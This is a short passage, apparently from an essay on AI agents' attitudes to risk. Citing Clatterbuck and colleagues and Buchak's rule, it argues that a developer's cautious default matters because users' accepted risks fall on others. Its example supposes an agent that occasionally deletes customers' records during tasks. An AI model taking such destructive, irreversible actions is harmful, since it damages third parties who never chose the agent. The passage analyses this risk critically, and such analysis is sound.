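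A user's attitude to risk also can't justify imposing risks on other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers have duties to society as well as to users, and they discuss whether agents should be more cautious by default. Buchak's rule would support a cautious default when an agent doesn't know its user's attitude, but a developer's default applies to every user who doesn't change it. If an agent accepts a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a customer's records on each task, a billion tasks will destroy about 1,000 sets of records. Each user might reasonably accept that risk for the convenience, but the customers whose records are deleted didn't choose the agent or its settings.
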